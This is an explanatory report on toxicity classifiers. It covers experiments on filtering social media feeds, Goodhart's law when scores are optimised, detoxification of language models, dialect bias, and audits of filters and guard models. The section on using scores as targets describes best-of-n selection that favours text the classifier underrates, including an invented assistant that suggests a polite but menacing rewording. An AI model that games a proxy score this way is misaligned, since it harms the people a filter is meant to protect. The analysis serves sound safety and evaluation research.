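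Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, did measure how people felt. Their extension worked on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, and hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33. They ran the experiment twice, during the 2024 American election campaign and again in the summer of 2025, and assigned people at random to four groups:

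| Group | Share of participants | What the extension hid |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | 30% | Text scoring above 0.33 for toxicity |
| Toxicity and alienation filter | 30% | The same, plus text scoring above 0.7 for "alienation", language that treats people as inferior or as outsiders |
| Random hiding | 20% | About as much text, chosen at random |
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing |

Participants completed two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression, once at the start and again after six weeks. The researchers could analyse data from 664 people. Toxic text made up 7.75 per cent of what the two control groups saw and 0.05 per cent of what the two filtered groups saw.

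Filtering made people feel worse, raising a combined index of symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either, which had been 31 per cent at the start, rose by 12 percentage points. At twelve weeks the index was still 0.13 standard deviations higher, though this figure is less precise because fewer people answered.

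Random hiding did no detectable harm. Symptoms in that group were 0.08 standard deviations lower than in the group that lost nothing, a difference that chance could explain. The shorter feed therefore probably isn't what made the filtered users feel worse. But the estimated effect of the filter depends on which control group it is compared with. The filter raised symptoms by 0.20 standard deviations compared with random hiding, which implies a rise of only about 0.12 compared with hiding nothing.

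Hiding random posts for comparison also doesn't show that removing *hostility* caused the effect. Posts that score above 0.33 probably differ from random posts in many other ways, such as having more swearing, more jokes between friends and more arguments about the news. A better test would be to hide calm posts by the same people on the same subjects.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.25. In a study this size, an estimate must be about 0.10 or more to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were smaller than that, any significant estimate would exaggerate it. The team planned to enrol about 2,578 people but enrolled 1,394, of whom roughly half completed the six-week survey. Equal shares dropped out of the filtered and control groups, which makes it less likely that dropouts created the result. The researchers disclosed several departures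 from their preregistered plan, but the analysis as registered gave a similar rise of 0.12 to 0.14.

The finding seems surprising given experiments by Allcott and colleagues, in which people who temporarily gave up Facebook felt slightly better, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that giving up a platform removes many things at once, including the pictures of other people's lives that make users feel inferior, so toxic posts may not be what makes Facebook users feel worse.

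Jigsaw and the Civic Health Project, a non-profit, paid for this experiment. The result does not make Jigsaw's classifier look good, so bias in Jigsaw's favour is unlikely to explain it.

### Half a year of reordered feeds

The largest of the browser experiments found no effect on well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 Americans used altered or unaltered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 election. The team tested five new ways of ranking posts, some chosen through a competition. Together, these slightly reduced *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. An index of it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap itself by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Well-being, measured by how often people said they had felt cheerful,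 calm or rested, changed by −0.003.

We can learn little about toxicity scores from these pooled figures, because three of the five rankings added news or replaced political posts, and a fourth only promoted constructive posts. The fifth, which 1,400 people received, also used Perspective to move posts and comments down the feed if they scored high for qualities such as insult, identity attacks and moral outrage. In this group, polarization fell by 0.042 and trust in other people rose. Well-being changed by 0.003, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to +0.06.

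Even in this group, demoting toxic posts may not be what reduced polarization. The ranking that promoted the same constructive qualities without demoting anything reduced polarization by 0.015. That reduction was not significant, but it was too close to the other ranking's result for the researchers to tell the two apart. Comparing the two rankings is the only way to isolate the effect of the toxicity scores, and a reliable comparison would need far more people.

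Jigsaw paid part of the cost of these two rankings, and some of its staff built the classifiers and co-wrote the paper. Three people who co-wrote the mental-health study also worked on this one, and the two projects shared software. The results are therefore less independent than separate papers would suggest.

### Harm outside the feed

None of these experiments contradicts the evidence that online hatred contributes to violence, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress. They cite research by Müller and Schwarz that links online hate speech to violence against minorities. They also cite a study by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz that associates NetzDG, a German law that required large platforms to remove illegal posts, with fewer hate crimes.

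A questionnaire about readers' moods would not detect this kind of harm, because the victims may never have opened the site. Violence is also far too rare to measure in an experiment with volunteers. If one user in 100,000 committed an attack in a given year, a year-long trial with 9,386 people would probably include no attackers, with or without a filter.

Researchers therefore have to compare whole places or periods, such as Germany before and after the NetzDG law. This gets much closer to the harm that people fear most, but the law wasn't randomly assigned, so the conclusion depends on how well researchers can estimate what would have happened without it. Even if hate crimes fell after NetzDG, that would not validate a toxicity score or help a newspaper choose a threshold that protects people. NetzDG concerned illegal posts and applied to everybody who used the platforms, whereas the browser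 filters hid both rude and hateful posts from a few hundred volunteers.

The largest omission is the people who are targets of abuse. Some participants in the five field experiments will have received insults, but the main results average them with people who only saw others quarrel. The evidence about targets comes mostly from surveys such as the Wikimedia Foundation's, which have no comparison group and rely on respondents' own explanations for withdrawing. Researchers can't ethically arrange for people to be abused, but they could offer protection to a randomly chosen group of people who are already being abused.

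### Why the results seem to conflict

One filter reduced the time people spent on a site and another did not. One worsened mental health, and a reordered feed left well-being unchanged. The interventions were much less alike than the word "toxicity" suggests:

| Experiment | What happened to toxic text | How much of the feed | Time to main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, 2022 | Hidden above 0.3 (mostly Detoxify) | 6.6% of posts and comments | 6 weeks |
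| Second Nextdoor trial, 2023–24 | Hidden at 0.70 or above (Perspective) | About 0.06% of posts | 60 days |
| Mental health, 2024–25 | Hidden above 0.33 (Perspective) | About 8% of posts and comments | 6 weeks |
| Reordered feeds, 2024–25 | Moved down, in one of five rankings (Perspective) | Nothing hidden | About 4 months to the last survey |

The difference in dose may explain why Nextdoor's members carried on as before. But it can't explain why hiding toxic posts would raise anxiety when moving them down the page did not, because the reordering was substantial, with posts moving by about 30 per cent of the list's length on average.

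Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that filtering cut people off from their friends. Even an ugly quarrel shows readers what the people around them care about, and a filter removes that information along with the ugly language. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which supports this explanation. The effect on symptoms was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances than by celebrities and organisations. The effect was about 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 on Reddit, where people gather around subjects more than friendships. The explanation would also fit the reordering experiment, because people could still find demoted quarrels if they scrolled far enough.

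This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave had shown an unexpected worsening. The figure of 0.34 comes from the second wave alone, and a programming error left out one of the three standard questions. Adding later answers from the first wave reduces the figure to 0.21. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to have feeds full of friends, and people who have such feeds may differ in other ways that make them more sensitive to change.

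Politics probably explains only part of the filter's harm. Only about 9 per cent of toxic posts on Facebook were political, compared with 25 to 34 per cent on X, yet the effect was nearly as large for Facebook's users. Politics may still play some role, because the filter harmed Democrats and Republicans more than independents, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning favoured the user's own side. Losing allies' angry posts could make people feel alone in their views.

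Another possibility is that the toxicity score groups together texts with opposite effects. In the mental-health study, 10.1 per cent of distinct posts and comments scored above 0.33 for toxicity, and 6.0 per cent scored above 0.7 for alienation, meaning language that treats people as inferior. Only 3.5 per cent did both, so about two-thirds of the "toxic" texts were not alienating by this measure. A threshold of 0.33 also includes comments that most raters would not call toxic, which Vidgen and colleagues found even among comments with much higher scores.

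Hiding a friend's swearing could make someone lonelier, while hiding a slur could spare them distress. The average effect of hiding both would then depend on how much of each the feed contained. In the survey experiment, readers disliked the hateful post but not the profane one, which supports this possibility. Nobody has tested it in the field by hiding hateful text from one group and merely profane text from another. People fared about the same when "alienating" posts were hidden along with toxic ones as when only toxic posts were hidden, but the extra rule removed just 1.5 per cent more of the feed, too little to settle the question.

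Who volunteers, and chance, may also affect the results. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and all three browser experiments enrolled people who use social media on a computer and agree to let researchers watch them. Teenagers on phones could react quite differently. The ranges for the two mental-health estimates also nearly meet. A true harm of around 0.05 standard deviations would be at the bottom of the range in one study and at the edge of it in the other, although the studies used different questionnaires. Until somebody repeats the mental-health experiment with several thousand people, it is safer to treat the worsening as a serious possibility than as a settled fact.

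None of the experiments that reduced people's exposure to high-scoring text found that they became healthier or happier. A platform that reports a falling average toxicity score has shown that its readers see less of what raters dislike. It may also have reduced how much they write in anger or how bitterly they regard the other party. But it can't treat the lower score itself as an improvement in their well-being.

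### A test that Samira's newspaper could run

The newspaper wants to protect people who receive frightening replies, so it should measure recipients instead of readers. It also has two candidate scores, one trained on rudeness and the other on fear, and can set them against each other:

1. In every group, a moderator immediately deals with replies that contain an open threat, so that nobody goes without protection for the sake of the study.
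2. The editors assign each commenter at random to one of three groups and keep them there for three months.
3. Before publication, a moderator reads the highest-scoring replies to each person. For the first group the rudeness score selects them, and for the second the fear score does. For the third group the moderator reads the same number of replies, chosen at random.
4. At the end, the newspaper asks everyone, including those who have stopped posting, whether any reply made them afraid or led them to change what they do offline.

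The moderator spends the same amount of time on each of the three groups, so any difference between them comes from which replies the moderator read. If fewer people report fear in the second group than in the first, the fear score is the better guide to this harm. If neither group has fewer reports of fear than the third, both scores are useless for this purpose, however well they predict raters' judgments.

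For an outcome that people either report or don't, the number needed per group is about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ (difference between the groups)²

where p is the average share of people who report it. If 10 per cent of one group had been frightened and 7 per cent of another, this gives about 1,400 people per group, or 4,200 in all. A local newspaper may not have that many commenters and would have to join with others.

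The newspaper could start with a much smaller test, in which editors pick 500 published replies, 100 from each fifth of the scale, and ask each recipient whether the reply frightened them. A hundred replies per band is enough to distinguish a band where 5 per cent frightened the recipient from one where 20 per cent did. Some of the most frightened people won't answer, and those who do may be describing a whole week of replies instead of one. Still, the newspaper would have its first estimate of how often a comment that scores 0.2 does the kind of harm that one such comment did to Samira.

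## Using the score to train or filter other models

The social media experiments used toxicity scores to hide text that people had already written. Developers of language models also use these scores to influence what a model writes. They remove high-scoring documents from the training data, train the model to write lower-scoring text, or have it draft several replies and keep the lowest-scoring one. Each method selects for low scores, so it can favor harmful text that the classifier wrongly scores low as easily as harmless text.

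The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly a measure fails as a target depends on its errors.

### Choosing the lowest of 100 scores

Suppose a text's score equals its harm plus an error. Harm and error are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of one unit.

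This score is good enough for measuring harm across many texts, because its errors mostly cancel out. In a random sample of 100 texts, the average score is typically within about 0.1 units of the average harm.

Now suppose that a program picks the lowest-scoring of 100 texts. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 units, because the variances of harm and error add up. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the middle, so the chosen text scores about 3.5 units below average. The general rule for its harm is:

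fall in harm = fall in score × variance of harm ÷ (variance of harm + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so harm falls by about 1.8 units. The rest of the fall in score is error, because the program has favoured texts whose harm the classifier underrates. Choosing from 10,000 texts would lower the score by 5.4 units and harm by 2.7, so selection would still help, but harm would fall only half as much as the score.

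The score also becomes worse at ranking the texts that remain. Its correlation with harm is 0.71 across all texts but only 0.30 among the lowest-scoring 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that for normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly.

The result is worse if huge errors are more common than equally large differences in harm. The most extreme scores are then mostly extreme errors, and score and harm can become negatively correlated among the selected texts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors, selecting less than the best 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99. Maier and colleagues likewise distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage.

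### When a lower score brings more harm

Errors in toxicity scores are unlikely to be independent of harm, since a polite threat is both dangerous and easy to underrate. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that a link between error and harm doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect when extreme values of both are rare. But this can't hold for every kind of link, as an invented example shows.

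Samira's newspaper offers an assistant that rewords angry comments before people post them. A man has written an abusive reply to Samira, and the assistant produces three kinds of rewording:

| Rewording | Share of rewordings | Toxicity score | Chance of frightening Samira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the insult | 38% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| States the complaint plainly | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Is polite but hints that he watches her | 2% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

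Across all rewordings, the score correlates with the chance of harm at 0.89, which most researchers would consider excellent. The assistant generates several rewordings at random and suggests the one with the lowest score:

| Rewordings compared | Average score of the suggestion | Chance of frightening Samira |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

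When the assistant chooses from four rewordings, it usually suggests the plain complaint instead of the insult. With 100, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one is a polite hint, and the assistant then always suggests it. As the number of rewordings grows, the score keeps improving, but the harm first falls by half and then rises to more than twice its starting level. A test on randomly chosen rewordings would show little of this problem, because only one in 50 is a polite hint.

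### A proof about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine when such a reversal is bound to happen. In their model, people care about several things, but the program's goal includes only some of them. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being, but they include only the first two in the goal because the others are hard to measure.

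In the model, more of each thing is better, but increasing any of them uses up a limited resource, such as users' attention. The program maximizes a goal that rises with each thing it includes, as far as the resource allows. If the program settles on a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the program could reduce it further to gain more of something the goal includes.

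That outcome isn't necessarily bad overall, so the main theorem adds two conditions. The first, *compactness*, roughly means that for any chosen level of overall value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The second is that something the goal omits can fall low enough. If both hold, pursuing the incomplete goal to the end pushes overall value down to the chosen level or below, however low that level is. Conversely, if compactness fails, some incomplete goal can be pursued to the end without this result.

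In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In one of Neth's examples, two things are valuable, which could be how polite a chatbot is (x) and how well it serves minorities (y). Overall value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A program that maximises only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for an overall value of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if both started at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so a developer can't use it to predict whether optimisation will make things worse than they are now. It is too weak because the theorem needs the omitted things to be able to fall far enough, and here the floor at zero prevents that.

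It is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point. Squeezing the same values onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order would make compactness fail, but the program would still move from the better state to the worse one.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when something the goal omits is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present. Pursuing the goal as far as possible is then worse than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply to a chatbot, because a developer can ask whether a perfectly polite model that was useless to some users would be worse than the current one.

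Neither version establishes how soon the damage begins, and developers stop optimizing long before a score reaches its minimum. The proofs give them a reason to look for losses in whatever the score leaves out, but developers need experiments to measure those losses.

### Early attempts to detoxify language models

Most of the direct experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used models far weaker than today's. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had models write 25 short continuations of each sentence opening in their collection. Perspective scored the results. DeepMind researchers used the same test the following year, when Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried stronger methods on a model of their own. The figures show how often at least one continuation reached a score of about 0.5:

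| Model and method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unaltered | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, with a list of rude words blocked | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-2, trained further on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, steered by a toxicity classifier as it writes | 17% | 49% |
| DeepMind's model, unaltered | 44% | 87% |
| DeepMind's model, trained only on documents scoring up to 0.05 | 17% | 41% |
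| DeepMind's model, keeping the best of up to four drafts | 5% | 31% |
| DeepMind's model, with filtered training, filtered drafts and steering | 1% | 8% |

Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten continuations per opening from the steered version of GPT-2, instead of 25, because the method was so slow. This gave the steered version an unfair advantage, since it had fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

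Perspective was also less reliable on machine-written text, even before anyone optimised against it. Three of the researchers judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 texts, and their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the human-written documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method, using a slightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions. The raters also found the detoxified models less toxic on average. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives.

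Much of this would happen even if detoxification never exploited the classifier's mistakes, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags as toxic text becomes rarer. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of toxicity when a model rarely produces toxic text.

The remaining errors often involved the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered documents. A developer who kept training the model to lower that score would have been teaching it to avoid the subject.

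The automatic scores also showed a gap between dialects that human raters did not find. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model produced a high-scoring continuation for 22 per cent of those in African American English and 14 per cent of those in white-aligned English. The human raters' average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, too close to tell apart with 100 samples of each.

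### What the models lost

Researchers often test how much worse a language model has become by measuring how well it predicts real text. The loss is again cross-entropy, now for predicting the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. *Perplexity* expresses this loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

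DeepMind's strictest filter kept 22 per cent of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the model's loss by 7 per cent on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34 per cent on those most likely to be toxic. The loss rose more on text about actresses than on text about actors, and more on African American English than on white-aligned English. The unfiltered model had predicted text about actors and actresses equally well, so filtering created the gap between them.

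*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of damage from four methods applied to GPT-2. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. All four methods were trained on Jigsaw's comments, whose labels linked minorities and their dialects with toxicity.

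Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of another detoxification method, the ratio rose to almost 400. At that extreme setting, the model was of little use to anyone writing in African American English.

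Crowd workers also compared continuations by the original and detoxified models. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but strayed from the topic more often, especially when the opening was in African American English. A person who writes in African American English would have to switch to another variety of English to get a sensible answer from such a model. The study used only 100 openings, enough to reveal a large difference in quality but not to measure it precisely.

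### Keeping some toxic text in the training data

Filtering training text is still common, but companies say less about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined 55 technical reports on language models and training data. Their summary lists four models or model families with a toxicity classifier and ten whose reports mention no filtering for harm. They found that recent reports describe filters more vaguely than earlier ones. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as explicit profanity or pages from particular sites. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic removal of sexual content and personal data, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

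A filter built for one kind of text can misjudge another. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with old books and newspapers, where a classifier trained on web text reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". Word lists were no better, since "bitch" in one newspaper collection always meant a female animal. The researchers therefore had the language model Llama 3.1 label two million passages and trained a new classifier on some of those labels. However, they chose Llama and refined its instructions using only 15 human-labelled passages, so how far the new labels differ from human judgement remains largely unmeasured.

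Filtering can also remove the examples a model needs to learn to recognise abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it could distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones.

They then steered each model as it wrote, by shifting its internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of openings from the ToxiGen collection. The model's loss on ordinary web text is in brackets:

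| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| 10 per cent from 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it scored less than half as high as the clean model, at almost the same loss. Strong steering brought its score close to zero but damaged its predictions more than it damaged the clean model's. A standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers also worked better on the model trained on 4chan text, lowering its score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Increasing the share of toxic text beyond roughly 10 to 15 per cent made these methods less effective.

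The results are promising, but all the toxicity scores came from Perspective, and no people rated the detoxified outputs. This matters most for ToxiGen, because Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful but slur-free statements in that dataset. A steered model could have scored 2.6 partly by producing politely worded contempt. The models also had only about a billion parameters (adjustable settings), and the best share of toxic text in the training data could be very different for a large model.

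Whether to filter also depends on the purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering suppressed selected harmful capabilities in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and that the suppression held up well against attempts to restore them through further training. Filtering is therefore useful when developers want a model to lack some dangerous knowledge. But a chatbot has to recognise abuse in order to answer an abusive message sensibly or help a moderator.

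### An audit of filters and guard models

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four training-data filters with three guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of a finished chatbot. They used English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged:

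| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Classifier trained on banned Reddit communities | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% |
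| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The same four also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the other two filters flagged both at nearly the same rate. Dolma, the only system in the table known to have learned from Jigsaw's labels, was not one of the four.

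Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the figures don't describe the web as a whole. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test on ordinary web pages, the same list of sexual words removed only about 2 to 4 per cent of sentences naming a person. Stranisci and colleagues also didn't compare sentences with similar content. If pornographic advertising on the web mentions transgender people more often than cisgender people, that advertising explains some of the gap. But a filter that removes other writing about transgender people along with the advertising still leaves a model with less to learn from.

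Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of keeping or losing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guard models flagged. Dolma had flagged one sentence they would have kept, which explained how doctors examine warts. Others they would have kept offered political opinions or first-hand accounts of discrimination.

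The 88.5 per cent comes from a sample in which Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included a large share of sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it is not the filters' general error rate. A flag from only one system is more likely to be a mistake than a flag from all of them. The two students also disagreed on 15 per cent of sentences (kappa 0.46). The result is good evidence that many of the texts that only some systems flag are worth keeping, but it can't show how many such texts a filter removes from a whole training collection.

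The guard models agreed most closely with the crudest filter, a list of sexual words. Kappa with that list was 0.25 for Llama Guard and about 0.50 for the other two models, and it was much lower with every other filter. A developer who cleans training text with the list and then checks the finished chatbot with one of these guard models may therefore make some of the same mistakes at both steps.

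### One tool as teacher, filter and examiner

Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective came to be used for several purposes in the same line of research. Researchers used its scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods of steering language models, and developers used them to filter training text. Researchers then evaluated the resulting models on benchmarks that also used Perspective. This is *circular evaluation*, in which a model can get a better grade for making the same mistakes as Perspective.

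Suppose two chatbots each give toxic replies 2 per cent of the time. Chatbot A writes a tenth of its replies in African American English, for users who write that way. Chatbot B can't write in the dialect because a filter removed it from the training text. The classifier used to score them catches 80 per cent of toxic replies. It also wrongly flags 26 per cent of harmless replies in the dialect and 4.5 per cent of other harmless replies, the rates found for one Twitter-trained classifier in research on dialect bias. The measured toxicity is then 8.1 per cent for A and 6.0 per cent for B. B scores lower only because it has lost a useful ability, and the same classifier, used as a filter, would have caused that loss.

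Using one classifier to select a model's outputs and another to grade them doesn't necessarily make the grades independent. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to choose among their model's drafts, so that Perspective wouldn't both select and grade them. But they trained that classifier on Jigsaw's public comments, so it probably shared many of Perspective's errors. They still used Perspective to filter the training text, because it best matched the automatic test. Researchers will continue to grade models with related classifiers after Perspective shuts down. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that they often grade detoxified text with classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data, though they also use human ratings to check the scores.

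RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective both to select the openings and to score the continuations, so when Jigsaw retrained the tool, the retraining changed both which openings counted as toxic and how the continuations scored.

### Safeguards for a score used as a target

A model trained or filtered with one score should be graded with another, learned from different raters answering a different question. Samira's newspaper could use its rudeness score to choose among rewordings and its fear score to grade them. To check that the two scores are separate, the editors could collect harmless texts that the first wrongly flags and see how often the second flags them too. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels wherever possible, or a classifier that anyone can inspect, with its calibration reported.

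Validating the new outputs requires new human ratings, because optimisation produces text that was rare when people made the old ones. The sample must include the lowest-scoring outputs, since a polite threat would score low. Welbl and colleagues sampled more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this. This was sensible for studying false alarms, but a team looking for missed harm should also sample many low-scoring texts. People who want to get abuse past a classifier also look for text that scores low, so the ratings have to continue after launch.

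**Limits on selection.** The newspaper's assistant did best with four rewordings, but the editors couldn't have known that from the score. They would have to increase the number gradually, have people who can see the whole thread rate the suggestions at each step, and stop when the ratings no longer improve. To detect the rise in frightening suggestions from 11 per cent at four rewordings to 17 per cent at ten, they would need about 550 ratings at each step. They would need only about 15 to detect the jump to 61 per cent at 100 rewordings.

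Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a program can avoid the decline if it leaves everything outside its goal unchanged, or if people keep revising the goal as conditions change. Neth objects that both remedies require measuring the things that were too hard to put into the goal. Neth makes the more modest suggestion that people stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse and look for a better goal. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, which people can often learn from regular human ratings.

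**Tests of what was lost.** A team should compare the model before and after filtering on harmless text by and about different groups. A large difference in loss is a clear warning, but a small one is weak reassurance. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter lets through at least a share ε of a model's drafts, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) ÷ n

If a filter passes at least one draft in four, the limit for a 100-token document is 0.014, which is very small compared with the model's usual loss of 2.4. A filter could therefore reject every draft about actresses and hardly change this measure. The team also needs people from the affected groups to try the model with their own questions and dialects.

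If developers keep the documents a filter removes, they can count whose writing was removed and restore any documents removed by mistake. Arnett and colleagues suggest deleting less. They attach a content warning to mildly toxic historical texts and have a language model rewrite the most toxic ones, so that the rest of their content stays available for training.
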